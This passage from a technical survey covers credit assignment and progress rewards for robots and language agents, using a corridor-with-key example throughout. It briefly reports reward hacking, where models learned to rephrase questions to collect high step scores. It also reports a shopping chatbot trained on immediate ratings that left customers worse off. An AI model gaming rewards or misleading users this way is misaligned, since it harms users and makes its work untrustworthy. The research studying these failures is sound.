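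Comparisons of whole runs can supplement these time labels. Robometer, for example, uses both, which lets it learn from failures. But like a single final reward, a comparison doesn't show which steps mattered. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a failed run can keep some of its progress and a successful run can lose progress and then recover it.

| Source of labels | Walking to the key | Walking to the door first, in a run that later succeeds |
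|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Progress | Progress |
| Reversed video | Progress forward, regress backward | Progress forward, regress backward |
| Annotated stages | Progress, if fetching the key is a stage | Progress, unless someone marks it as an error |
| Comparisons of whole runs | No label of its own | No label of its own |

### A block that has to go back

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressCompass*, tested what happens when the current image doesn't show how far a task has come. Their benchmark, released that September, has 24 robot tasks with five recorded episodes each. They hand-picked every task for this difficulty and divided the 120 episodes into 552 subtasks.

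In one task, the robot has to carry each of three red blocks from its blue mat to a green mat and back again, working from left to right. If each of the six trips is worth the same, progress should reach 33 after the first block returns and 67 after the second. In the example Zhang and colleagues show, the estimated progress instead fell at each return. The blocks look alike, and an image of a block leaving the green mat doesn't show which blue mat it came from. The finished scene also looks like the starting one, so a measure that compares the scene with a picture of the finished task would rate the task complete before the robot moved. Its score would then drop when the robot carried the first block away, even though the task requires that step.

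Other tasks led to different errors. One estimate had already reached 78 after a robot had inserted one of three tubes. When a robot had to press a button eight times, the estimate barely changed from one press to the next.

If two frames look the same but their true progress differs by $\delta$, any model that sees only the current image will be wrong by at least $\delta/2$ on average across the two. For the corridor's floor camera, the average error over the ten frames of the shortest plan is therefore at least 13 points.

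Showing the model earlier frames removes this limit in principle, but the model may still miss the relevant ones. The benchmark's episodes average about 600 frames, and Robometer used eight frames for each estimate in these tests. If the only evidence of an earlier event lasts 10 frames, eight frames drawn at random from 600 will miss it with probability $(1 - 10/600)^8$, or 87%.

A model that receives the right frames still has to interpret them. To score the moment when the robot carries the middle block back, the model has to infer that the left block has already made its round trip and the middle one has already been to the green mat, so this is the fourth trip of six. A few seconds later, the same video supports a different conclusion. Zhang and colleagues call the needed conclusion the *context* and distinguish it from the history, which is only the record of what the camera captured.

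Five models were run twice on the same episodes to measure how much the context matters. In the first run, each model got the instruction for the whole task. In the second, it got a handwritten instruction for the current subtask and the clip of that subtask. The table shows the average error in points. In the middle column, each subtask's estimate starts from the true progress at that point. In the last column, it starts from the model's estimate at the end of the previous subtask.

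| Model | Whole task | Subtask, true starting point | Subtask, model's own starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM | 18.0 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Robometer | 25.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| TOPReward | 31.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| VLAC | 24.4 | 4.5 | 17.1 |

With the true starting points, the errors fell by 77% to 82%, and the estimates improved in 93.3% of the paired subtasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can estimate progress but lose track of their position in the task without context. The figures are better evidence that the models need context than that they can estimate progress, because the correct position accounts for much of the improvement. In a task with five equal subtasks, a program that was told the current subtask and always guessed that subtask's midpoint would be off by only 5 points on average, if progress rose evenly. The models did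 about as well, on a benchmark that averages 4.6 subtasks per episode.

The last column is a harder test, and errors there fell by only 7% to 70%. The setup also helped the two models with the largest reductions. Robo-Dopamine received the last frame of each clip as its picture of the goal, and the researchers rescaled TOPReward's scores so that the highest in each clip was always 100. Either arrangement could hide a subtask that the robot failed to finish.

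Zhang and colleagues then replaced the handwritten context with general-purpose models. One model lists the steps the instruction requires, identifies the current one and describes how the scene should change when it is complete. Robometer scores only the frames since that step began, and a second model checks whether the described change has happened. A third keeps the record. This system, also called ProgressCompass, reduced Robometer's average error from 25.4 to 9.3 points without retraining. When the researchers withheld the description of the expected change from the checking model, the error rose to 17.5 points, mostly because more episodes stayed on a step that the checking model never marked complete.

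This is a promising way to judge detours, since carrying a block off the green mat becomes a step with its own end point. However, the instruction in the block task says that the block must go back, so the result doesn't show whether the system could infer an unstated prerequisite, such as fetching a key. The system also never reopens a step it has accepted, so if the robot later knocked a returned block off its mat, the count of completed steps wouldn't fall.

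### Labels for mistakes and recoveries

Models need real examples to learn what lost progress looks like. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 robot episodes. In 1,953 of them, a robot centers a parcel, flips it and pushes it away, skipping any step that isn't needed. In the rest, it picks up a medicine bottle, turns it so that a camera can read its code and puts it in a basket. Annotators marked the stages and any frames showing a mistake, such as a dropped object or a grasp that closed on nothing. Only 263 episodes contain a mistake, and every episode ends in success.

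Within a stage, the target normally rises in a straight line. During a marked error it falls at rate $\beta$ per frame, and afterward it climbs at a new rate $\alpha^+$ that brings it back on schedule by the end of the stage:

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right), \qquad \alpha^+ = \frac{B - (v - \beta L)}{d - c}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of increase before the error, $v$ is the target when the error begins, $L$ is the error's length in frames, $B$ is the target for the end of the stage, and $d - c$ is the number of frames left in the stage. Suppose the target should rise from 0.25 to 0.50 over a 100-frame stage, or 0.0025 per frame. An error starts at frame 40, when the target is 0.35, and lasts 20 frames. The target falls to 0.30 and then has to rise by 0.005 per frame, twice the original rate.

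The size of the fall depends on how long the error lasts, not on how far it sets the robot back. If one robot drops a bottle and another closes its gripper on air for the same length of time, their targets fall equally, although the second robot has lost only time. Wang and colleagues describe these targets as a proxy.

REMORA, a model trained on the dataset, carries a compact visual memory from frame to frame. It assigns probabilities to 201 levels of progress. When several levels look plausible, it picks the one closest to its previous estimate, which lets the estimate fall but discourages sudden jumps. The table compares REMORA with SARM, the earlier stage-based model, trained on the same targets. Errors are in points out of 100, and a ranking score of 1 means the model put the frames in the same order as the targets.

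| Task | Test episodes (with mistakes) | Error, REMORA | Error, SARM | Ranking, REMORA | Ranking, SARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 196 (1) | 1.10 | 1.77 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | 120 (25) | 3.31 | 3.47 | 0.959 | 0.978 |

REMORA outperforms SARM most clearly on parcels, where almost nothing goes wrong. On bottles, its average error is only slightly lower, and SARM orders the frames better. REMORA's estimates are much smoother on both tasks. Choosing the level closest to the previous estimate seems to help with mistakes, since the error on bottles rose to 6.04 when the researchers used the median of the probabilities instead. But the averages cover whole episodes, and marked mistakes take up only about 3% of the annotated bottle footage, so the averages don't show how accurately either model scores the mistakes.

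### When undoing is part of the plan

ReSTEP has no label for a planned setback. The target rises if an annotator treats the setback as ordinary work within a stage and falls if the annotator marks it as an error. Neither task requires the robot to undo finished work, so the training data contains no examples of steps that look like losses but should earn credit.

These labels could still handle recovery from a premature success, such as putting a cold mug in the cabinet. If the marked error covers only putting the mug away, the target correctly rises as the robot takes the mug out again. But if the annotator extends the error until the mug is back in the gripper, taking it out counts as regress. Annotation instructions should therefore specify where an error ends.

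Nie and colleagues avoid assigning exact numbers to mistakes. Event2Reward learns from time labels only on successful runs with no marked trouble. For other runs, annotators mark where progress stalled or the robot lost something it had achieved, and the model learns which frames should score lower than which others. If the robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the penalty for a frame during the loss is

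$$\ell(t) = \max\left(0,\; p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\right)^2$$

where $p_t$ is the model's score for that frame, $p_a$ and $p_r$ are its scores just before the loss and after the recovery, and $m$ is a margin of at most 0.1. If both outer scores are 0.6, the model avoids a penalty only by scoring the frame at 0.5 or less. A grasp that misses counts as a stall if the robot wasn't holding anything yet, whereas ReSTEP's target would fall.

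Adding the comparisons to the time labels raised the robots' average success rate over the course of training from 19.6% to 36.7% on four simulated tasks. The rate was 19.4% when the researchers added comparisons of whole runs instead. It was 19.1% when they kept the extra video but turned off the new penalty, so the gain came from marking where progress was lost. Marking the five imperfect runs used to adapt the model to each real-robot task takes only about one minute of human effort.

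However, the definition of a loss risks penalizing planned setbacks. Annotators mark "regression and recovery" when the robot loses an achieved state and later restores it. The Eight Puzzle fits this description because tile 2 has to leave its correct place and return before the top row is complete. A model trained on such a label would learn to score the middle of a necessary maneuver below its beginning. Nie and colleagues tell annotators not to automatically treat waiting as a stall if the task requires it. A similar exception for required undoing would help, but their four event types don't include one. The model also receives some reversed clips labeled as decreasing, which reinforces this scoring pattern.

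*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer set the scale directly, by supplying several images from one successful demonstration, each with a progress value. The model then places every new frame on that scale. On 90 unfamiliar tasks, where about 60% of runs failed, the larger version had an average error of 9.8 points. A version trained on time labels had an error of 24.6, but its training data also contained no failed runs, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. When a robot lifted a fork and dropped it outside its box, Yuheng's estimate fell from 68 to 3, while Robometer's was 71.

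A designer who already knows about a detour could give Yuheng an image of the agent at the key and assign that image a value of 33. But Yuheng scores each frame by itself, so it can't distinguish a block that hasn't left its mat from one that has returned to it. Liu and colleagues mention that recognizing stirring, or telling opening from closing, may require several frames.

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks the current step and rewards progress only within it. A language model divides the task into steps and writes a reward function for each, and a vision-language model checks images to determine when to move to the next step. In the block task, this would allow one reward for approaching the green mat and another for leaving it, without the two conflicting. In tests on simulated tasks, robots succeeded 67.8% of the time on average when the rewards were applied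 one step at a time, compared with 42.8% when the same rewards were all active at once. Both groups of robots also received the current step number as input.

In a larger comparison on 75 simulated tasks, RoboStep reached 49.0%, while five models that score progress from images reached between 4.4% and 11.8%. RoboStep had an advantage in this comparison because its reward functions could also read exact positions from the simulator.

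Unlike ProgressCompass, RoboStep can return to an earlier step. The researchers disturbed trained robots partway through four tasks and let the vision-language model correct the step number. The robots recovered in 76.0% of trials, compared with 1.5% when the step number could not go back.

Moving on too early lowers success more than staying on a finished step. In a separate test with simulated checking errors, wrongly accepting unfinished steps 30% of the time reduced success from 94.0% to 21.8%. Wrongly rejecting finished steps at the same rate reduced it only to 66.0%, because the robot could stay on the step until a later check accepted it.

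## Estimating a step's worth from outcomes

Elapsed time, stage labels and image comparisons all describe how far a task seems to have come. A designer can instead estimate how much a step changed the chance of success. A policy tries to finish the task many times from the state before the step and many times from the state after it. Each attempt is a *rollout*. The designer then compares the two success rates, and a detour earns credit if the rate is higher after it, even if it looks like a retreat.

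### Letting a policy finish the episode

If $\mu$ is the policy that finishes the episode and each state gets $N$ rollouts, the estimated worth of a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\hat c(s,s') = \frac{\text{successes from } s'}{N} - \frac{\text{successes from } s}{N}$$

With many rollouts, this estimate approaches $V_\mu(s') - V_\mu(s)$, where $V_\mu$ is the chance of success under $\mu$. If transitions are deterministic, there is no discounting and only success earns a reward, that difference is the step's advantage under $\mu$.

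Suppose the policy that finishes the corridor always walks right. Without the key, it ends up at the locked door from any cell, so its success rate is 0. Once the agent enters cell 0 and picks up the key, walking right leads to the goal, and the success rate rises to 1. All the credit for the detour goes to the step into cell 0. The two steps before it get no credit, and a step away from the key gets no penalty, because a policy that never goes to fetch the key fails however close to it the agent starts.

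A more random policy gives better estimates. Suppose it moves left or right with equal probability until it either picks up the key or reaches the door, and then always walks right. From cell $k$ without the key, its chance of success is $(5-k)/5$, which is 0.4 at the start and rises by 0.2 with each step to the left.

| Policy that finishes the episode | Cell 3 to 2 | Cell 2 to 1 | Cell 1 to 0 | Cell 3 to 4 |
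|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin tosses until the key or the door | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Best policy, no time limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best policy, nine steps in all | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The best policy is nearly useless for estimating a step's worth when it has unlimited time, because it recovers from every mistake. With a limit of nine steps, its rollouts expose the wrong turn, because no policy can make up the two lost steps.

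Rollouts are also noisy. With 16 rollouts from each state under the coin-tossing policy, the correct first step would look useless or harmful about one time in six. Smaller effects take far more rollouts to measure. When success rates are near 50%, a designer needs about 800 from each state to measure a gain of 5 percentage points with a standard error of 2.5 points.

The number of simulated steps grows steeply with the length of the task, because longer episodes have more states and each rollout takes longer to finish. If every rollout takes as many steps as the original episode had left, scoring a nine-step episode with 16 rollouts per state takes 720 simulated steps, while a 90-step episode takes 65,520. The designer also has to be able to return to the same state repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible with a real robot or a live website.

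### Who should finish the episode

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, studied the choice of finishing policy for language models that solve math problems. Here a state is the solution so far and a step is its next line. They call the model in training the *base policy*, $\pi$, and the model that finishes the solutions the *prover*, $\mu$. Their score for a step combines the two:

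$$Q_\pi(s_h,a_h) + \alpha\,A_\mu(s_h,a_h), \qquad A_\mu(s_h,a_h) = Q_\mu(s_h,a_h) - Q_\mu(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

The first term is the base policy's chance of reaching the right answer after step $h$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is progress, which is how much the step changes the prover's chance of reaching that answer.

Progress matters because the chance of success after a step depends on the earlier steps as well as on that step. In one of their examples, a search that keeps the partial solutions with the best chances retains a step that lowered its solution's chance by 5 points and discards one that raised its solution's chance by 20 points. Training on chances can fail more severely. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded models with a strong prover's chance of success, the models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a pointless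 restatement, so every restatement earned a high score, much as the corridor agent could collect high values by staying beside the goal.

The prover has to differ from the base policy because training on outcomes already rewards each step, on average, by its advantage under the base policy, and adding the same quantity again provides no new information. According to their analysis, a good prover's advantages must vary across the steps that the base policy might take and must not conflict too much with the base policy's own advantages. In the corridor, the coin-tossing policy's advantages vary at every step of the detour, while those of the policy that always walks right vary only at the last.

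They recommend building provers from the base policy itself, by letting it try each problem $K$ times and keeping the best attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability $Q$ and a perfect checker picks the winner, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. The best $K$ depends on how hard the task is for the base policy:

| Effect of a step on one attempt | Measured progress, $K=1$ | $K=4$ | $K=32$ |
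|---|---|---|---|
| Success rises from 1% to 2% | 1 point | 3.8 points | 20.1 points |
| Success rises from 40% to 60% | 20 points | 10.4 points | 0.0 points |

In tests with Google's Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, $K=4$ worked best for searching with the smallest model, ahead of both 2 and 32. A stronger model was not always a better prover either, as the 27-billion-parameter model searched more accurately with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

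Running rollouts during every search would be too slow, so Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict progress from rollouts collected beforehand. It helped to sample many different solutions with few rollouts each when the budget was small, and to run more rollouts from each step when it was larger. Searching with these predictions was over 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions by predicted outcome, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Using the predictions in reinforcement learning raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards alone and required about a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier process reward models with automatic labels had gained only 1 to 2%.

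These results are about written mathematics, where the prover can continue from any line. An agent working in an environment may need a prover that can open the door as well as one that can find the key.

### Promise and progress in agent tasks

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, applied the same two quantities to language-model agents. In their motivating example, an agent posting a comment on a website may first have to detour to the login page and then come back. They argue that a judge should therefore score both *promise*, the chance of success after an action, and *progress*, the change in promise since the previous action.

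The example supports their conclusion less directly than it seems. If the agent must log in before posting, opening the login page already raises an accurate estimate of promise, so a promise judge can correctly credit a step that a distance judge gets wrong. The case for adding progress must therefore depend on what happens when the estimates contain errors.

AgentPRM is a single model, $M$, that estimates promise. Its training penalizes two kinds of error, where $\hat Q_t$ is the label for step $t$:

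$$L = \tfrac12\left(M_t - \hat Q_t\right)^2 + \beta\left[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\right]^2$$

A model that overrates every step by 0.1 incurs only the first penalty, 0.005 per step. Overrating one step by 0.1 and underrating the next by 0.1 leaves that penalty unchanged but adds 0.04 for the false drop between them (with $\beta = 1$, as in the paper). The second term thus pushes the model to get the direction of change right, which it needs to do to judge detours.

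To avoid running rollouts from every state, Xi and colleagues make the labels from complete episodes and the model's own current predictions. They first calculate how much each prediction differs from the one before it, plus any reward:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}$$

They then add up the later differences with shrinking weights, $\hat A_t = \sum_k (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}$, and set the label to $\hat Q_t = \hat A_t + M_{t-1}$. The last step's label is the actual outcome. Suppose all the predictions start at 0, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.95, as in their experiments. The first successful nine-step trip through the corridor then gives the first step left a label of 0.95⁸, or 0.66. Wasted steps in a successful run get similar labels at first. The model learns to tell wasted steps from necessary ones only by seeing many episodes with different results.

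For each task, an agent with 3 billion parameters kept eight partial attempts at a time and tried eight continuations of each. The table shows the results of choosing among the continuations with AgentPRM, with a model that estimates only promise, and with a model that predicts only the final outcome.

| Judge | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
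| Promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

BabyAI is a grid world with keys and locked doors, and TextCraft requires agents to make Minecraft items from ingredients, so both contain prerequisites. AgentPRM's lead over the promise model is large in TextCraft. In BabyAI it is only 0.7 points, but it grows to 11.7 points with a narrower search of two attempts and two continuations. Each test set has only 90 to 100 tasks. The two judges also learned from different labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the progress term. In a separate test, removing only that term lowered performance.

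Labeling each step from 16 rollouts used 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM's method in WebShop and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI, and search with the resulting judges did slightly worse. But the rollout method gave a step a label of 1 if any of its 16 rollouts succeeded and 0 otherwise, which discards most of the information. In the corridor, the coin-tossing policy succeeds 40% of the time from the start and 20% of the time after a wrong step. This rule would almost always give the start a label of 1, and would give the state after the wrong step the same label 97% of the time. Averaging the rollouts might have narrowed AgentPRM's lead.

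### Reasoning back from the outcome

Finished episodes already contain information about which steps mattered. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, extract it by asking how likely the agent was to have taken an action, given what happened later. They write this *hindsight probability* as $h$ and compare it with the policy's ordinary probability:

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{outcome} \mid s)}$$

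The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference.

Take 100 corridor episodes by the coin-tossing policy. About 40 succeed, and about 30 of those began with a step left. The hindsight probability of left is therefore 0.75, against an ordinary probability of 0.5, and the ratio is 1.5. The advantage of stepping left is (1.5 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as the rollout estimate, but nobody had to return to cell 3 and start again. The general formula applies the same correction to each later reward $R_k$:

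$$A_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) - r_\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k \ge 1}\left(\frac{h(a \mid s, X_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right)\gamma^k R_k\right]$$

Here $X_k$ is the state reached $k$ steps later and $r_\pi(s)$ is the policy's average immediate reward. Rewards that the action doesn't influence have a ratio of 1, so they drop out and add no noise.

One of their tests resembles a task with an early key and a late door. Only the agent's first choice matters. The agent then passes through states that look the same whichever choice it made, collecting random rewards, and at the final state it receives a reward or penalty that depends on that choice. Methods that estimated value partway along failed because the middle states contained no information about the first choice. Methods that used the whole return learned, but did worse as the random rewards grew noisier. Hindsight credit based on the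 state reached was the most robust. A second version, based on the total return, did no better than the ordinary method because it also had to model the noise.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a task with a key, a door and apples to collect in between. In one version, the apples are worth a total of either 100 or 10 points, depending on the episode, and opening the door adds only 1. The estimated advantages for an agent that always collects the apples and never picks up the key are as follows.

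| | Apples worth 100 | Apples worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate, key and door | 46 | −44 |
| Ordinary estimate, neither | 45 | −45 |
| Hindsight estimate, key and door | 1 | 1 |
| Hindsight estimate, neither | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary estimate subtracts the average for all episodes, so luck with the apples hides the key's effect. At that noise level, measuring the effect with a standard error of half a point would take about 16,000 episodes of each kind. The hindsight estimate subtracts what the apples were worth in that episode. This is valid only because taking the key doesn't affect the apples. If the designer also subtracted something that the key made possible, such as the door opening, the key would lose the credit it deserves.

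Hindsight estimates can only use evidence that the episodes contain. The policy that always walks right never succeeds from the start of the corridor, so it produces no successful episodes to reason back from.

### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) had earlier proposed a four-stage method for replacing a late reward with smaller ones along the way.

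1. Collect finished episodes and their returns.
2. Train a network with a memory to predict the final return after every step, from the episode so far.
3. Reward each step with the change in that prediction, $g_t - g_{t-1}$.
4. At the end, add the difference between the actual return and the last prediction.

For the coin-tossing agent in the corridor, an accurate network predicts 0.4 at the start of every episode, then 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on the way to the key. Each step of the detour therefore earns 0.2, and the walk to the goal earns nothing. With accurate predictions, even a learner that considers only immediate rewards can learn that going left is better.

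The correction in the last stage makes the rewards in each episode add up to the original return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that, as a result, the best policy stays the same even if the predictions are poor. Poor predictions can still mislead the learner for a while, because they produce false rewards that cancel out only at the end.

In two of RUDDER's tests, the correct route loses points at first. In one, an agent must walk to a time bomb, defuse it and run away. Every move toward the bomb loses points and every move away earns some, while the large reward for visiting the bomb arrives only at the end, and only half the time. In the other, the best opening loses 50 points and then earns 150 points 18 steps later, while every other opening earns 50 at once. Over 100 trials of each test, RUDDER learned significantly faster than the alternatives. The alternatives in the second test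 included potential-based shaping, which adds rewards but leaves the original reward delayed.

The advantage was much smaller across 52 Atari games, where RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 and the standard method in 23. Chance alone would often produce a split that uneven. RUDDER helped most in four games chosen for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where it moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers caution that the method may not be worth using when rewards are prompt, and that its network works poorly on very long episodes.

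Later methods simplified the second stage. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that fits a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the return, another that spreads the return evenly across steps, and a compromise that estimates the return from random subsets of steps. Spreading the return evenly has the same weakness as GRPO, since it can't separate wasted steps from useful ones.

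### Hindsight credit for language agents

The hindsight ratio is hard to calculate for a language model because the model can phrase an action in countless ways. HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimates it with the agent's own model. After an episode, HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action the agent took. It divides this probability by the average hindsight probability over the episode, rather than by the action's original probability. It then adds the resulting credit to the usual outcome-based advantage.

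That substitution can favor the wrong steps. Suppose the model's hindsight probabilities were exact for an agent that chooses its moves by coin toss and takes the shortest route through the corridor.

| | Three steps to the key | Six steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | 1.50, 1.33, 1.25 | 1.00 each |
| Divided by the episode's average | 0.84, 0.75, 0.70 | 1.12 each |

The agent always walks right once it has the key, so those six steps are certain with or without hindsight and deserve no extra credit. HCAPO's formula still ranks them above the detour. A safeguard removes negative hindsight adjustments from successful episodes, so the detour wouldn't lose credit, but would gain less than the routine steps after it.

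In practice, HCAPO still improved on GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate from 77.6% to 91.4% in ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% in WebShop. Spreading some credit to neighboring steps raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%, which makes sense if a decisive action depends on the steps just before it. The extra calculations took only 8.3% of training time, because the model scores existing actions instead of generating new ones. However, GiGPO, which compares attempts that pass through the same state, reached 90.8% in ALFWorld and 72.8% in WebShop without hindsight prompts. Most of the gain over GRPO may therefore come from having step-level credit at all.

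*GraphHCA* (September 2026) identifies the hindsight probability as the hard part to estimate and proposes a closed-form calculation. It also describes GraphGPO, which merges all attempts at a task into one map and scores each step by whether it shortens the path to the goal. In the corridor, that map would credit the whole detour once a single attempt had succeeded. *RELACE* (October 2026) also estimates credit from the likelihood of actions in retrospect.

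### A question that pays off in the next turn

Chatbot ratings usually cover one reply at a time, which puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage. If someone asks who won the football championship, a confident answer about the wrong sport can look more complete than asking which sport they meant, because the clarifying question doesn't answer any of the request.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) scored each clarifying question by the share of simulated users who ended up with the answer they expected. They started from factual queries for which different people expected different answers. The simulated users replied to each candidate question according to the answer they wanted, and the chatbot then gave its final answer. If half the users mean American football and half mean soccer, a direct answer can satisfy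 only half of them, while a good question can lead to answers that satisfy all of them. They broke ties in favor of the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

The table gives F1 scores for the final answers to 1,960 test queries. F1 measures how well the answers match the expected ones, on a scale of 0 to 100, and penalizes both missing and wrong answers. Every chatbot in the table always asks a question first.

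| Chatbot's base model | No preference training | Questions rated alone | Rated by likelihood of the right answers | Rated by whether the answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 27.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |

Rating questions by the later answers beat rating the questions alone by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, since the ratings of questions alone came from a general-purpose reward model that didn't know the expected answers. Looking ahead also didn't always help. On Llama 2, rating questions by the likelihood of the right answers did worse than rating the questions alone.

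The questions helped even when the query had only one accepted answer. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted, so their replies may have contained hints. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that stated the answer, but the remaining replies could still have narrowed the possibilities.

Learning when to ask was harder than learning what to ask. A version of the Llama 2 chatbot that could choose between asking and answering scored 24.3. Its choices matched human labels of query ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices made at the same rate. The experiment also stopped after one question, so it can't measure a question's benefit if that benefit arrives several turns later.

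### When the simulated future is wrong

In 2025, Liang and colleagues extended the idea from the next turn of a conversation to the decision that follows it. Their method, RLHS, trained the shopping chatbot described earlier on ratings given after a simulated outcome. They describe the difference from ordinary feedback with two averages:

$$\text{Foresight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s)], \qquad \text{Hindsight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[U(s)]$$

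Here $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the customer if the world is in state $s$. With foresight, the rater averages $U(s)$ using their own beliefs $b$, which depend on their state of mind $z$ after talking to the chatbot. With hindsight, the average uses a simulator's probabilities $P_W$, which the conversation can't change.

Besides ratings and regret, the RLHS user study measured how well the purchases served people. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have been enough scored 0.8. People advised by the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, worse than if they had all bought nothing. Those advised by the RLHS chatbot averaged 0.43. Immediate ratings tracked these scores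 for the RLHS chatbot but had no significant relation to them for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. The study used ten shopping scenarios and prewritten chatbot replies, and the purchases weren't real.

Liang and colleagues argue that this method can help even when the simulator is inaccurate. If its estimate of how often televisions break is wrong, the chatbot can't exploit the error by praising a television more warmly, because the praise isn't part of the simulator's input. The argument applies to errors that don't depend on what the chatbot does.

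It gives less protection to an agent whose own actions go into the simulation. Suppose a simulator of the corridor leaves out the lock. The goal then appears to be three steps from the start, and fetching the key looks like six wasted steps. Every rollout will repeat this error, so running more of them only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Before trusting simulated outcomes, a designer should try the prerequisites in the real environment, with and without the step in question, and check that the simulator gives the same results.

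## Rewarding subgoals

Once a designer has confirmed that the agent needs the key, the simplest way to use that knowledge is to make getting the key a subgoal. The judge can stay as short-sighted as before, but it now scores each step by the change in distance to the current subgoal, which is first the key and then cell 6.

| Step | Judged by distance to the goal | Judged by distance to the current subgoal |
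|---|---|---|
| First step left | −1 | +1 |
| First step right | +1 | −1 |
| Each step right with the key | +1 | +1 |
| Whole nine-step plan | +3 | +9 |

Scoring can go wrong when the subgoal changes. The agent is one step from its old subgoal just before it enters cell 0, and six steps from its new one just after. A program that subtracts the second distance from the first will score the pickup −5, the worst score of the episode. The designer can avoid this by scoring each step against the subgoal that applied when the agent took it, or by counting all the steps left in the nine-step plan.

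### Options and their judges

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a task between a level that chooses subgoals and a level that acts to reach them. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) described the upper level's choices as *options*, courses of action that can last many steps. An option has three parts, shown here for the corridor.

| Part | "Fetch the key" | "Go to the goal" |
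|---|---|---|
| Start condition: where the agent may choose it | Any cell, without the key | Any cell, with the key |
| Inner policy: how the agent acts during it | Left | Right |
| Stopping condition: when it ends | The agent has the key | The agent is in cell 6 |

A single action counts as an option that lasts one step. Korf's stored sequences of moves are options too, with an inner policy that makes the same moves whatever happens.

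If option $o$ starts in state $s$ and lasts $k$ steps, its value is the reward collected on the way plus the discounted value of the state where it ends:

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ o\right]$$

From the start of the corridor, fetching the key takes three steps and ends in a state worth 0.590, so that option is worth 0.9³ × 0.590 = 0.430. Walking to the door takes two steps and ends in a state worth 0.349, so that option is worth 0.9² × 0.349 = 0.282. The gap of 0.148 is almost twice the gap between a first step left and a first step right, which makes the correct choice easier for a noisy judge to identify.

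Each level has its own judge, with its own window and its own question.

| | Within an option | Between options |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the shortest plan | Nine moves | Two choices |
| Window | One step | Three steps, then six |
| Question | Is the agent nearer its subgoal? | Is the task closer to success now that the agent has the key? |
| Is a short view enough? | Yes | Only if the judge knows what the key is for |

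Myopia does harm only in the upper judge. If that judge also scores by distance to cell 6, it gives fetching the key −3 and walking to the door +2, so the agent never gets the subgoal of fetching the key, which would have made the detour score well.

The upper level also has to be able to abandon an option before it finishes. Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can do better than planned if it compares, at every step, the value of continuing its option with the value of choosing again. Suppose the agent has reached cell 2 on its way to the key when a spare key appears in cell 4. Continuing is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.478 and turning around is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The lower judge would score turning around as a step backward, so the upper level has to overrule it. A time limit on the option similarly keeps the agent from getting stuck when the key isn't where it should be.

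### The key in Montezuma's Revenge

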